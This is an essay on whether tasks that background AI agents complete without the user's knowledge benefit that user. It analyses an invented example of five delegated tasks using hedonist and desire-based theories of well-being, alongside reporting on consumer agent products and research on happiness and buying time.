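# Whether Unseen Task Completion by Background AI Agents Benefits Users

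## What background agents do and what it means for a result to benefit someone

A background agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for a user over time without the user's continuous attention. The user states a goal and connects accounts such as email, a calendar or a payment card. The agent may then pay bills, compare prices, watch for events or write to companies on the user's behalf. It brings some decisions back to the user and completes other tasks without asking.

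An unseen completion is a delegated task that an agent finishes without the user reviewing the result or learning of it. Whether unseen completions make the user's life go better depends partly on what the agents do and partly on what makes a life go well, which philosophers dispute. Someone who saves $100 without knowing it still has $100 more to spend. What a person gains is much less obvious when an agent fulfils one of their wishes but nothing in their daily life changes.

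### What agents do without asking

OpenAI launched background agents named Dots on 29 September 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe them as always-on agents that make progress between conversations. The user gives a dot a goal, connects the apps it needs and defines what it can do on its own. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, so it keeps running after the user closes the chat. It can then return results for review.

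Both the user and OpenAI limit what a dot can do on its own. Users can write Custom Rules that sort actions into those the dot performs independently, those that need approval and those it may not perform (Digital Trends, 2026). When a dot has no assigned task, it looks for ways to help. Riley (2026) reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that the dot's connections to the owner's apps are read-only during these searches, so it cannot send messages or change anything. Actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information must first pass an automatic check. Riley also describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His agent noticed and prepared the invoice without his involvement, then waited for his approval before sending it.

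Users can change how much ChatGPT does in connected apps without asking them. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes the general settings. Under "Always ask", ChatGPT requests permission even to read an app's information. Users can also let it read freely, or let it both read and take low-risk actions. Under "Allow all actions", it performs any supported action without further prompts. OpenAI warns that this last setting carries elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu, although it may be available for a single app or account. Actions that may need extra review include purchases, emails, deletions and sharing sensitive personal information.

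On 2 December OpenAI began to extend Dots from its more expensive plans to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, and to users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026), dots now interrupt users less often to ask about actions they have already permitted, though they still ask before important ones. OpenAI is also adding an activity view, which Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* describes as a screen where users can see what a dot is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished.

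Agents still ask the user before spending money. In November OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, at first for subscribers to its Pro plan in the United States. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026), the dot assembles the purchase, and the user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a substitute card number to pay the shop only after the user approves. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) likens the Wallet's check on each purchase to the way Muse operates. Muse is the personal agent that Meta released in the United States on 8 September, and it also runs on a dedicated cloud computer.

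Most consumer products, then, still ask before they spend money, and fully unseen completion is only part of current use. It suits monitoring, searching and small permitted actions better than shopping. This may change. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) reported that OpenAI expects users to eventually hand over whole purchases, approving them in advance within limits such as a spending cap, certain types of goods or a time period. An approval given in January could then cover a purchase in June that the user has stopped thinking about.

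Visa has begun a live pilot with BILL and Billtrust, two companies whose software handles paying and collecting invoices. Smith's *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments*, published by Bloomberg, reports that AI agents in the pilot initiate and complete invoice payments without human authentication. The agents are less independent than this suggests. The Paypers' *Visa, BILL and Billtrust pilot agentic B2B payments* explains that suppliers' online portals have often required proof of a human user, so finance staff had to enter payment details by hand even after their company had approved the invoice. In the pilot, the portal recognises BILL's agent and lets it in.

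The pilot automates the making of payments but not their approval. According to the companies' press release, carried in Investing News Network's *Visa, BILL and Billtrust Launch First Live Pilot*, payment controls follow the customer's approved payment instruction, and the system gives visibility into the authorization and completion of each payment. The customers are companies, which have no well-being of their own, so the people who might gain are the staff who no longer type invoice numbers into portals.

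### Three things "unseen" can mean

"Unseen" can describe three different situations. A step is *unapproved* when the agent takes it without first asking the user. A result is *unreported* when the user receives no message saying what happened. An effect is *unnoticed* when the user never becomes aware of it in any form.

Any of these can occur without the others. Suppose a dot has standing permission to reschedule meetings, moves one, and texts its user to say so. (OpenAI began rolling out a test version of texted updates in late October.) The user did not approve that particular change but knows the result. A manager who approves an invoice and never hears whether the payment went through has approved the step but doesn't know the result. Someone whose agent switches them to a cheaper phone contract without telling them may notice more money than usual in their account at the end of the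 month without knowing why.

A task can be an unseen completion even when the agent has logged every step, because the user may never open the log. Still, a user who could have looked up the result in an activity view in ten seconds is in a different position from one who had no way to find out.

The task also has to be completed for the user to benefit. Help Net Security noted that some websites may block agents' purchases and fraud systems may flag legitimate ones, so an order the user approved may be declined or cancelled. Users notice some failures later, such as when a parcel does not arrive. But when even a successful task would leave nothing to notice, a user who never checks cannot tell whether it was completed.

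Existing descriptions of autonomous agents mostly assume that someone can check the agent's work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant lets the agent lead and gives advice and preferences when it requests them. An approver steps in only for decisions that need consent, roughly as a shopper using ChatGPT Wallet does. An observer can only monitor the agent and stop it in an emergency.

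Observer is the most hands-off role in the scheme, but it still assumes that the user is able to watch, since an emergency stop is of little use to someone who doesn't know there is an emergency. The scheme classifies agents by how much involvement they leave open to users. Two people with the same agent and settings are therefore both observers, even if one reads the log every evening and the other, who has not opened the agent since setting it up in January, has a year of completed tasks they haven't seen.

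### Well-being and benefit

Well-being, or welfare, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. An agent can therefore produce something valuable without benefiting its user. For example, donating a user's old books to a school may help the pupils a great deal even if the user's own life goes no better.

A direct benefit makes a life go better in itself, while an instrumental benefit does so only through its effects. Pleasure is the usual example of a direct benefit. Money is usually given as an instrumental one, because it benefits its owner only when it buys something, prevents something or eases a worry. Most of what people delegate to agents is meant to bring instrumental benefits. But a person may also delegate something they want for its own sake, and then it is harder to say what kind of benefit the result could be.

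Theories of well-being differ over what benefits people directly. On experience-based theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that their experiences are good, for instance because they contain more pleasure than pain. On desire-based theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. A desire counts as satisfied when what the person wants is the case, whether or not they know it or feel satisfied. On objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge or achievement, are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them.

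Whichever theory of well-being one holds, a result benefits a user if the user's life goes better with it than it would have gone without it. If W₁ is the user's well-being given the result, and W₀ is what it would otherwise have been, the benefit is W₁ − W₀. If the difference is negative, the result has harmed the user.

A result benefits someone if it leaves them better off than they would have been without the agent, even if they are worse off than before. Suppose a landlord plans to raise the rent by $100 a month and an agent negotiates the increase down to $40. The tenant pays more than last year but $60 a month less than they would have without the agent. An agent can also do a task correctly and make no difference to anyone, for example by paying a bill one day before an automatic bank transfer would have paid it. Activity logs are therefore not enough to measure a benefit, because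 they record what the agent did but cannot record what would have happened if it had done nothing.

### Maria's five tasks

Each theory can be applied to the same invented example. In January, Maria gives a background agent five tasks. She never opens its log, and it sends her no messages.

The agent pays Maria's electricity bill of $90 a month, which she used to pay herself and paid late about twice a year. It negotiates her internet plan down from $70 to $58 a month. It watches for a safety recall of her child's car seat. She has told it to cancel whatever she does not use, and after one month it cancels a $12 monthly subscription she had forgotten. It also offers her late mother's photographs to the town archive, which accepts them in June, and Maria does not hear about it.

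| Task | With the agent | Without the agent | Saved in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Electricity bill | Twelve payments on time | Two late payments, with a $15 fee for each | $30 |
| 2. Internet plan | $58 a month | $70 a month | $144 |
| 3. Car-seat recall | The agent watches; no recall comes | Nobody watches; no recall comes | $0 |
| 4. Forgotten subscription | One charge of $12 | Twelve charges of $12 | $132 |
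| 5. Photographs | The archive accepts them | The archive never receives them | $0 |

The agent saves Maria $306. It also pays $1,080 for electricity over the year, but she would have paid that herself, so only the avoided late fees count as savings. The other savings also depend on what she would have done without the agent. If she had found the subscription at the end of April and cancelled it then, the agent would have spared her three charges and saved her $36 instead of $132. The $306 excludes the price of the agent. A Plus subscription costs $240 a year, so if Maria had bought one for these tasks alone, she would be $66 ahead.

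The money benefits Maria instrumentally on any of the theories, provided that it eventually does something for her. She can spend it even if she never traces it to the agent. The recall watch is less straightforward, because her year would have gone the same way without it. Any benefit from the watch must lie in protection against something that did not happen. Adding the photographs to the archive will never change anything Maria experiences, but she wanted them there, since she set the task.

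Under the approval rules of December 2026, a dot could not do all of this unseen. It could watch for a recall all year without prompting Maria, because that requires only reading. If it paid the electricity bill through ChatGPT Wallet, Maria would have to approve each payment, which would remind her of the agent twelve times a year. Bargaining with the internet provider and writing to the archive both require sending messages, and cancelling a subscription changes an account. OpenAI lists messages and changes to account settings among the actions that may need additional review, although a user on looser settings might see fewer prompts. Maria's arrangement therefore allows somewhat more unseen work than the standard consumer product, and is close to the advance approval within set limits that OpenAI expects to offer.

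## Benefits through money, time and relief

Maria never learns that her agent has saved her $306, an average of $25.50 a month, but the money can still benefit her through what it pays for. In August she sees that she can afford dinner with a friend, and she has a good evening that she would otherwise have missed.

Saving money can also spare Maria the unpleasantness of an overdraft charge. Groundwork Collaborative's *Taking on the Annoyance Economy* (2026), a report from an American advocacy group, mentions bank charges of up to $35 when a purchase as small as a cup of coffee briefly overdraws an account. If the agent's savings keep her balance above zero one week in October, she avoids the charge and the annoyance of finding it, and her total saving becomes $341. She can't notice this benefit, because a charge the bank never makes doesn't appear on her statement.

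### The experience requirement

In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), Roger Crisp defines hedonism about well-being as the view that only pleasurable experience is good for anyone and only painful experience is bad for them. The value of an experience depends on how enjoyable it is at the time and how much of it the person has. The dinner's value to Maria therefore depends on how much she enjoys it, regardless of where the money for it came from.

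Hedonism is the best known of the experience-based theories of well-being, which Hawkins (2016) calls "experientialism" in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*. Van der Deijl defends a broader version, in which other features of an experience, such as self-understanding, can add to well-being as long as the person enjoys it.

All these theories accept the experience requirement, a phrase James Griffin coined in 1986. Hawkins explains that philosophers have since used it in two ways. Some mean only that a good life must contain good experiences. Others, closer to Griffin's own usage, mean that something can affect a person's well-being only if that person experiences it.

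The phrase "enter experience" could suggest that Maria has to be aware of the result itself. More exactly, the requirement is that a person's well-being can differ between two possible lives only if the person's experiences differ. If Maria's year with the agent feels exactly like the year she would have had without it, then W₁ − W₀ is zero. If the two years feel different at any point, the requirement allows one to be better than the other, even if Maria doesn't know why.

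One argument for the requirement is that a benefit to a person has to make a difference to that person, and what happens in an archive across town makes no difference to Maria herself. But someone who thinks the acceptance benefits her will deny the premise, which is about as controversial as the conclusion.

Another argument concerns death. If Maria had died in May, many people would say that the archive's acceptance in June came too late to improve her life. The experience requirement explains why, since she could no longer experience anything. But a weaker rule explains this equally well: an event can directly benefit someone only if it happens while they are alive. That rule leaves open whether the acceptance benefits Maria if she is alive but never hears of it.

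Defenders can also point out that only beings with experiences seem to have well-being. Nothing can go well or badly for a rock, for example. The requirement fits this, but so does a desire-based theory if only beings with experiences can want things. None of these arguments makes a compelling case for the requirement, although it could still be true.

The best-known argument against it is Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives people whatever experiences they want while they float in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, which suggests that they care about more than experience. Hawkins doubts that refusals show this, since people might refuse because they distrust the machine or want to know what happens to those they love, whether or not knowing is good for them.

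She therefore changes the example. Molly lives a wonderful life to the age of 100. Her twin, Polly, spends the same century in a machine and has exactly the same experiences. Nobody has to choose anything, so distrust and curiosity no longer affect the judgment. If Molly's life still seems better than Polly's, well-being must depend on more than experience.

The photographs raise the same question on a smaller scale. Maria's experiences are identical whether the archive keeps the photographs or throws them away. Intuitions are probably weaker here than about the twins, because far less of her life is at stake.

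### What hedonism counts among the five tasks

A hedonist can count most of what Maria's agent did as a benefit to her. Provided that automatic payment doesn't lead her to use more electricity, the $306 the agent saved benefits her if the money brings her a pleasant experience, prevents an unpleasant one or eases her worries about money. The same is true on every theory that includes the experience requirement, though these theories differ on which experiences are good.

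The size of the benefit depends on Maria's circumstances, not just on the sum. If she is close to her overdraft limit, $30 might spare her a miserable afternoon, but even $306 might never change what she does if she has plenty of savings. The benefit can also arrive late, for example when she spends the money on a holiday six years from now.

If she never spends the $306, it stays in her account until she dies and her child inherits it. She still got something from the money if she liked seeing a larger balance. If she never looked, and would have lived the same way without it, she gained nothing on a hedonist view, although her child may gain a good deal.

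The archive's acceptance of the photographs is a purer case of an unseen result than the money, which Maria could at least have spent. The philosopher Richard Kraut holds that conscious experience is the only thing that directly affects the quality of a person's life. Theunissen points out that this commits him to denying that it matters to your life whether anyone actually reads and appreciates the work you spent your best years on. Someone who accepts that can easily say the same about whether the archive took Maria's photographs. Desire-based theories can count the acceptance as a benefit to Maria, because she wanted the archive to have them.

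### Expected and actual benefit

The watch for a car-seat recall changed only what might have happened. Its actual benefit, W₁ − W₀, can therefore differ from its expected benefit, which is the average of that difference over everything that could have happened, with each possibility weighted by its probability:

expected benefit = the sum of p × (W₁ − W₀) over all possibilities

Here p is the probability of each possibility, judged from what someone could have known in January.

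The following numbers are invented. Suppose the chance of a recall during the year is 2%. If there is a recall, there is a 60% chance that Maria would hear about it in time without the agent, a 35% chance that only the agent would catch it, and a 5% chance that neither would. If she keeps using a recalled seat, her child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being injured, and the grief and worry from an injury would harm Maria herself as much as losing 10,000 good days. Missing a recall is then as bad for her, on average, as losing 10 good days.

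| What happens | Probability | Average gain to Maria | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recall | 98% | 0 days | 0 |
| A recall, with the same result with or without the agent | 1.3% | 0 days | 0 |
| A recall that only the agent catches | 0.7% | 10 days | 0.07 days |

The expected benefit to Maria is 0.07 of a good day, or about an hour and 40 minutes. The child stands to gain much more, but this estimate doesn't include that.

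Almost no parent who sets such a watch gains anything close to an hour and 40 minutes from it. The agent prevents an injury only when a recall comes, only the agent catches it, and the seat would otherwise have failed. On these numbers, that happens for about one in every 143,000 parents who run the watch for a year. That parent gains 10,000 good days, and the rest gain nothing from the watching itself. Even the parent who gains would not know it, because she would see a replaced car seat and a healthy child, as many other parents would.

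There was no recall in Maria's year, so the watch had no actual benefit. She was still right to set it up if doing so took little money or effort, since she had to decide before knowing whether there would be a recall. Similarly, a household that buys fire insurance and has no fire may have made a sensible choice even though it gets no money back.

A hedonist can say that the lower risk itself was good for Maria only if it changed how she felt. If the agent had silently stopped checking in March, her prospects for the rest of the year would have been worse, but her life would have gone exactly the same way. Someone who thinks that being safe is good for a person in itself needs a theory other than hedonism.

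Unspent money has an expected benefit too. If Maria's boiler had broken in November, the extra $306 would have helped pay for the repair. It didn't break, so the money improved her prospects for the winter but didn't make the winter go any better.

### Time saved, and what it is worth

Agents can also save people time, but only on tasks they would otherwise have done themselves. Without the agent, Maria would not have haggled over her internet plan, looked for recalls, cancelled a subscription she had forgotten or written to the archive. The agent saves her time only by paying the electricity bill. If each monthly payment took her five minutes, she gains an hour over the year.

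Users often combine time and money when they describe their savings. CBS News' *How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks* includes interviews with two users of Wajo's agent, Fo. Megan Roszak, an executive coach and mother of twins, said that Fo booked an appointment with her electric company, saving her several phone calls and about 40 minutes. It also got her $250 back by handling returns of online purchases. She said she used to skip such returns because they were annoying, so the agent recovered money for her there but didn't save her time.

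Kevin Newman, the other user, estimated that Fo had saved him roughly 2,800 hours, or 70 forty-hour work weeks, on finding advertising leads for his small business and on personal tasks. He probably wouldn't have done all of this work himself, and if he wouldn't have, the figure measures how much work the agent did, not how much free time he gained. The agent also found a $60 claim from a settlement with Time Warner. These are anecdotes from users of a single product, and CBS News doesn't report any independent check of their estimates.

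The same article cites Groundwork Collaborative's estimate that tedious dealings with companies and public services cost Americans at least $165 billion a year. The group multiplied the approximate time people spend on each activity by average hourly earnings, then added fees and other losses. Alex Jacquez, Groundwork's policy chief, told Fortune (2026) that the group wanted to work out how much the lost time is worth in money.

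An agent could recover only part of that sum. Groundwork Collaborative's *Report Shows ‘Annoyance Economy’ Rips Off Consumers for $165 Billion Annually* attributes $90 billion of it, more than half, to junk fees, $41 billion to health care and over $32 billion to spam and robocalls. An agent that fills in forms can't do much about a compulsory fee, though it may find a seller that doesn't charge one. Companies can also block agents, and according to CBS News, Amazon, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase have banned them from carrying out transactions for consumers.

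Pricing time by earnings also leaves out what people do with that time. At $36 an hour, Roszak's 40 minutes would count as $24 whether she spent them on a walk or on hold with another company. For a hedonist, the benefit is the difference between how those 40 minutes felt and how they would have felt on the phone.

For *Buying time promotes happiness* (2017), Whillans, Dunn and colleagues surveyed 6,271 people in four countries and found that those who spent money on time-saving services reported being more satisfied with their lives. Such people might have been more satisfied anyway, so the team also ran an experiment with 60 working adults in Vancouver. Each participant received 40 Canadian dollars on each of two consecutive weekends, and had to spend it on something that would save them time one weekend and on a material object for themselves the other.

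MPR News' *Need a happiness boost?* (2017) says the researchers phoned participants after each weekend to ask how they felt. One person had bought polo shirts and another a bottle of wine. People reported a better mood and less stress after spending money to save time. *UX Happiness Insights*, a post on a website about digital well-being, reports average positive-emotion scores of 4.00 after the time-saving purchase and 3.71 after the material one, a difference of about 8%.

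Few people seem to think of spending money to save time. Medical Xpress' *Using money to buy time linked to increased happiness* (2017) reported that when 98 working adults were asked how they would spend a $40 windfall, only 2% described something that would save them time. An agent might therefore free up time that its user would never have thought of buying.

Later results are less encouraging. *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age* (Lok and Dunn, 2022) analysed a survey of 15,545 American adults who had applied for a loan with a financial company. Those who bought time in a typical month were slightly happier, by a tenth of a standard deviation. The gap was twice as large for people who had given to charity in the past month. The link between buying time and happiness remained after adjusting for age, gender and income, but was not statistically significant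 within any single income bracket. The survey also can't show whether buying time makes people happier, since happier people may be more willing to pay for help.

A much larger experiment found no advantage. Whillans and Dunn (2017) had suggested in a Los Angeles Times article, *Want to be happier?*, that time-saving services would particularly help women who come home from paid work to a "second shift" of chores. Whillans and West (2022), in *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor*, then studied working mothers in Kibera, a poor district of Nairobi, who did about 40 hours of unpaid work a week on top of their jobs. For three weeks, some women received vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, others received cash of the same value, and a control group received nothing. In all, 1,070 women completed the study.

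The vouchers reduced housework. On a scale from −3 ("decreased a lot") to 3 ("increased a lot"), women with vouchers rated the change in their unpaid work at −2.27 on average, against −0.67 for women who received cash. Yet the women who received vouchers, cash or nothing ended the study with similar levels of well-being, stress and conflict at home, and all three groups had improved. For well-being, the data were about 41 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did.

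Whillans and West had preregistered their predictions and expected the vouchers to do best, so the result deserves considerable weight. However, the two experiments tested different things. In Vancouver, the researchers compared one small purchase with another and measured people's mood within days. In Kibera, they compared vouchers with cash and with no aid, looking for a difference in well-being among women who earned one or two dollars a day. An affluent user of an AI agent has more in common with the people in Vancouver.

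There are further reasons to be careful about applying either result to agents. Someone who pays for a cleaner knows about it and comes home to a clean bathroom, and part of the pleasure may come from noticing. Participants in Vancouver also knew that they had just bought themselves some time. A user who doesn't know that an agent has completed a task can't get pleasure from noticing it, but the agent can still free up time for them to enjoy without thinking about the agent. Maria saves five minutes a month this way, far less than the three to seven hours a week that the Kibera vouchers were expected to save.

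### Relief at handing a task over

Maria may have felt better in January, before the agent had done anything. She used to worry about forgetting the electricity bill, and she had meant for years to do something with her mother's photographs. Giving these tasks to the agent took them off her mind.

Handing the task over relieves Maria because she believes that somebody is dealing with it. Until she learns otherwise, she feels the same relief whether the agent succeeds, fails or never begins. By contrast, cancelling the forgotten subscription saved her $132 but brought no relief, because the subscription had never been on her mind.

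Psychological research gives some reason to expect relief of this kind. In several studies reported in *Consider it done!* (Masicampo and Baumeister, 2011), unfulfilled goals kept related words easy to bring to mind and caused intrusive thoughts while participants read an unrelated text. Making specific plans for the unfulfilled goals eliminated these effects, which had usually been assumed to last until the goals were fulfilled.

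Examine's *How could lack of planning affect focus and attention?* describes one of the studies, in which some participants made a plan for studying and others didn't. Everyone then worked on unrelated tasks instead of studying, and those with a plan concentrated much better.

Handing a task to an agent is like making a plan, since both settle how the task will get done. Delegating might clear the mind more thoroughly. Someone who plans to pay a bill on Friday has to think of it again on Friday, but a user who has given an agent standing payment instructions does not, unless the agent asks for approval.

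Delegating a task might not always bring relief. Masicampo and Baumeister found that the effect of planning depended on how earnest people's plans were. The participants whose intrusive thoughts had stopped were the ones who went on to carry out their plans. By analogy, a user who half expects the agent to do the task badly may keep thinking about it. A confirmation could end the worry, although frequent notifications can cause worries of their own. The studies concerned people's own plans, so how well the finding applies to AI agents is a guess.

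The studies measured effects on attention and intrusive thoughts, which are slightly different from relief. These effects did not seem to require changes in how people felt about their goals. On a hedonist view, a clear mind is only an instrumental benefit. It makes Maria's life go better if not thinking about the electricity bill helps her enjoy her evening more.

False relief tends to end when a task has effects that the user will eventually feel. If the agent never paid the electricity bill, Maria would have a few calm weeks and then get a letter demanding payment, and a hedonist would weigh the calm against the shock. But if the archive had turned down the photographs and she never found out, she would have felt the same relief for the rest of her life. For this task, then, a hedonist has to say that an agent that did nothing would have been just as good for Maria as one that succeeded,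 as long as she trusted both equally.

The philosopher L. W. Sumner also gives happiness a central place in well-being, but he would disagree. He holds that a good life requires happiness, but that happiness counts for less when it depends on false information. Hawkins notes that this makes his theory lopsided, because people can be worse off than they think but never better off. If the archive rejected the photographs, Maria's relief would rest on a mistake, and Sumner could say that her life was going less well than she believed. If the archive accepted them, her relief would be well founded, but the acceptance would add nothing to her well-being beyond the happiness she already had.

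## Getting what one wants without knowing it

A hedonist would say that the archive's acceptance of the photographs did nothing for Maria, but on the simplest desire-based theory, it made her life go better. On that theory, a person benefits whenever any state of affairs they want obtains, whether or not they know it.

Lukas (2010) defends this theory in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* and states it in three parts. Every satisfied desire is good for the person who has it, and every frustrated desire is bad for them. The amount of good or bad equals the strength of the desire. The value of a life, or of part of a life, is the sum of these amounts.

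Suppose Maria wants the archive to have the photographs, and her desire has a strength of 4 on an invented scale. With the agent, she gets what she wants, which counts for +4. Without the agent, the archive would never have received the photographs, and her frustrated desire would have counted for −4. The benefit, W₁ − W₀, is therefore 8, whether or not she learns that the archive has them.

The theory can explain why people seem to care about more than experience, as Nozick's machine suggests. Lukas retells Thomas Nagel's example of a businessman who is happy because he believes his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In fact they all despise him and hide it perfectly. Many people think his life is going badly, and a desire theorist can say this is because he wants love and respect but has neither.

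Such examples mostly concern hidden harm, but *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being* (Choo, 2025) gives one of hidden benefit. A musician wants people to listen to her music and love it, and they do, but she never finds out. Choo finds it intuitive that this is good for her. That intuition is probably weaker than the one about the businessman. Someone could accept that unknown betrayals harm people and still doubt that unknown successes help them, but they would have to explain why the two differ.

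### The stranger on the train

The best-known objection comes from Derek Parfit. He imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and Parfit never learns that the stranger later recovers. The simple theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible.

Other philosophers have added odder examples, such as wanting the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. Lukas says he wants people in the 29th century to flourish, and he accepts that it would be good for him if they did. Most philosophers find this hard to believe, so many desire theorists count only desires about one's own life.

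Delegated tasks usually pass this restriction because people give agents their own bills, accounts and appointments to handle. Maria's electricity bill, internet plan and subscription are plainly her affairs. The car seat is her child's, but her child's safety is a large part of her life. The photographs were her mother's, but Maria had to decide what would happen to them.

The restriction is harder to state exactly. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* describes a proposal by Mark Overvold, on which a desire counts only if what the person wants could not be the case at a time when the person doesn't exist. The stranger could recover after Parfit's death, so Parfit's desire doesn't count. But the archive could also hold the photographs after Maria's death, so her desire doesn't count either. Even a desire that her electricity bill be paid fails the test, because her estate could pay it.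 A desire to live in a house with no unpaid bills passes, though she would hardly notice the difference between the two desires.

Heathwood objects that Overvold's test excludes too much. Some people want their team to win as much as they want anything for themselves, and a win seems good for them even though the team could win without them. A looser test, which requires only that a desire concern the person's own life, avoids some of these results but has vague borders. Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, objects that defenders of the looser test would have to explain how borderline desires affect well-being.

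Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, instead asks for whose sake someone wants a thing. A parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. If only desires for one's own sake count, the acceptance benefits Maria to the extent that she wanted it for herself, but not if she wanted it only for her mother's memory or for the town. This would also explain why an agent that books an anniversary dinner for a user's parents may benefit only the parents.

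Some philosophers think Parfit does not benefit from the stranger's recovery, simply because he never learns of it. If they are right, no one benefits directly from a task's completion without learning of it.

### Means, ends and what appeals to people

A person can also want something only as a means. Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants snow in the mountains because she is going skiing there. It snows, but she has had to cancel her trip, so the snow doesn't benefit her. Many desire theorists therefore count only intrinsic desires, desires for things for their own sake.

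On their view, paying Maria's electricity bill does not directly benefit her. She wants the bill paid to keep her electricity and avoid late fees, and she wants those things because they lead to other things, such as warm evenings and money to spend. The same holds for the cheaper internet plan and the cancelled subscription. These tasks benefit her only if they lead to something she wants for itself.

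Counting desires for things wanted as a means to something else would change little in the bill case. Without the agent, Maria would have paid ten of the twelve bills on time herself, so only two payments could affect whether her desire to pay on time was satisfied.

However, the restriction may exclude too much. Heathwood describes a father who very much wants to see A's on his son's report card, perhaps only because good grades lead to other things. Seeing the A's still seems good in itself for the father. Similarly, a user might be so pleased at the thought of paying the internet company less that the lower price seems good for him whatever he does with the money.

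Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, suggests a different distinction. In one sense, people want whatever they are disposed to pursue, and in another they want only what attracts them. He borrows an example from Justin Gosling, who has been working all morning and longs to go for a walk. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance who relies on his company, and with a sinking heart Gosling goes to see him. He must have wanted to make the visit in the first sense, since he chose it freely, but he didn't want to make it at all in the second.

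The strength of a desire also depends on which sense is meant. In the first sense, a person's strongest desire is for whatever they would choose over everything else, while in the second it is for whatever appeals to them most. Heathwood argues that only desires in the second sense matter to well-being.

People often delegate a task because doing it doesn't appeal to them, though the result may appeal to them a great deal. Someone can hate writing to archives but love the idea of the photographs being in one. Neither paying the electricity bill nor having it paid is likely to excite Maria, but she is disposed to make sure that somebody pays it, much as Gosling was disposed to visit his acquaintance.

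The recall watch resembles another of Heathwood's cases, which he takes from Fred Feldman. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears a visitor say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees and forms a desire not to be eaten by one. She would choose to satisfy this desire over almost any other she has that day. Yet her day is no better than if she had overheard nothing, because she knows there is no danger and feels nothing about it.

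Maria would likewise choose a safe car seat over almost anything else. If the danger seems too remote to trouble her, then on Heathwood's view the seat's safety adds little or nothing directly to her well-being. If she is seriously afraid that the seat might fail, her desire has the kind of force he thinks matters. Even then, she gained nothing from the watch itself, since the seat was safe without it.

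The photographs are the clearest case of a direct benefit without awareness, though this depends on why Maria wants the archive to have them. If she feels only that a good daughter ought to arrange it, her wish is like Gosling's wish to visit his acquaintance, and it doesn't count under Heathwood's theory. But if she loves the thought of somebody in fifty years seeing her mother outside the bakery where she worked, then she is attracted to this and wants it for its own sake, and it concerns her own family.

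On a theory with either restriction, the acceptance benefits her directly, even if her life never feels different. Heathwood would disagree, because he also thinks that to benefit, people must believe they are getting what they want.

### Adding up desires or judging a whole life

Lukas's theory adds up the value of every satisfied or frustrated desire. Some desire theorists look instead at what a person wants for their life as a whole, or for a large part of it. The results can differ, because people may prefer a life in which they satisfy fewer desires.

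Parfit used an imagined drug to argue against measuring a person's welfare by adding up their satisfied desires. Someone offers to inject you with it, after which you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. You will have a free supply for life, and the drug feels neither pleasant nor painful. Your total would rise greatly because you would satisfy a strong desire every morning, but few people would accept the offer.

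A background agent that looks for ways to help, as OpenAI's dots do, could raise the sum in a milder way. Suppose it proposed ten small improvements a week, such as a tidier folder or a new calendar colour, and Maria came to want each at strength 0.1. After a year it would have satisfied 520 new desires, worth 52 in total. That is more than six times the 8 she gained from the archive, although she would have wanted almost none of these things if the agent hadn't suggested them.

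A theory based on whole-life desires avoids this result. Few people care how many tidy folders they have over their whole lives. Maria may well want a life in which she looks after what her mother left behind, and the archive's acceptance would then help her live it. A different user might want a life in which she takes care of such things herself. For her, the same acceptance could count against the agent, even though she wanted the archive to have the photographs.

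Heathwood raises a problem for this approach. Some people live from day to day and never form desires about their lives as a whole, and their lives are not worthless. He also mentions that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer question whether desires about a whole life should always outweigh conflicting smaller ones.

His own theory still adds up satisfied desires but leaves out those that involve no attraction. He thinks that Parfit's addict is merely disposed to take the drug, so the daily doses don't benefit the addict. If they did appeal to the addict and had no bad effects, he would accept that they were a benefit, like a new hobby. By the same reasoning, the 520 improvements would benefit Maria only to the extent that she liked the idea of them. That seems right, and it removes most of the problem without requiring anyone to have a plan for their life.

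### Instructions that cover more than the user has in mind

Maria told her agent to cancel whatever she didn't use, but she may not have wanted it to cancel the subscription she had forgotten about.

She had no desire about that subscription in particular, since she had not thought about it for months. But she generally wanted not to pay for things she doesn't use, and the subscription was one of them. In this sense she wanted the agent to cancel it, just as someone who wants every window closed wants the attic window closed, even without thinking of it.

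A general desire can also be satisfied by something the person wanted to avoid. Forrester adapts an example from the philosopher John Perry, in which Perry notices a trail of sugar on a supermarket floor. He dislikes the owner and is glad that some shopper is making a mess, though he doesn't want to be that shopper. Then he sees that the sugar is coming from his own cart, so his general desire that someone make a mess is satisfied in the way he wanted to avoid.

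Maria's agent could put her in a similar position. Suppose she never reads her local newspaper but pays for it because she wants it to survive. If the agent cancels her subscription, it follows her instruction exactly but frustrates that desire. On Lukas's theory, the satisfied general desire counts for her and the frustrated particular one counts against her, so the result is bad for her overall if she cared more about the newspaper than about the saving. Cancelling the forgotten subscription frustrates no such desire.

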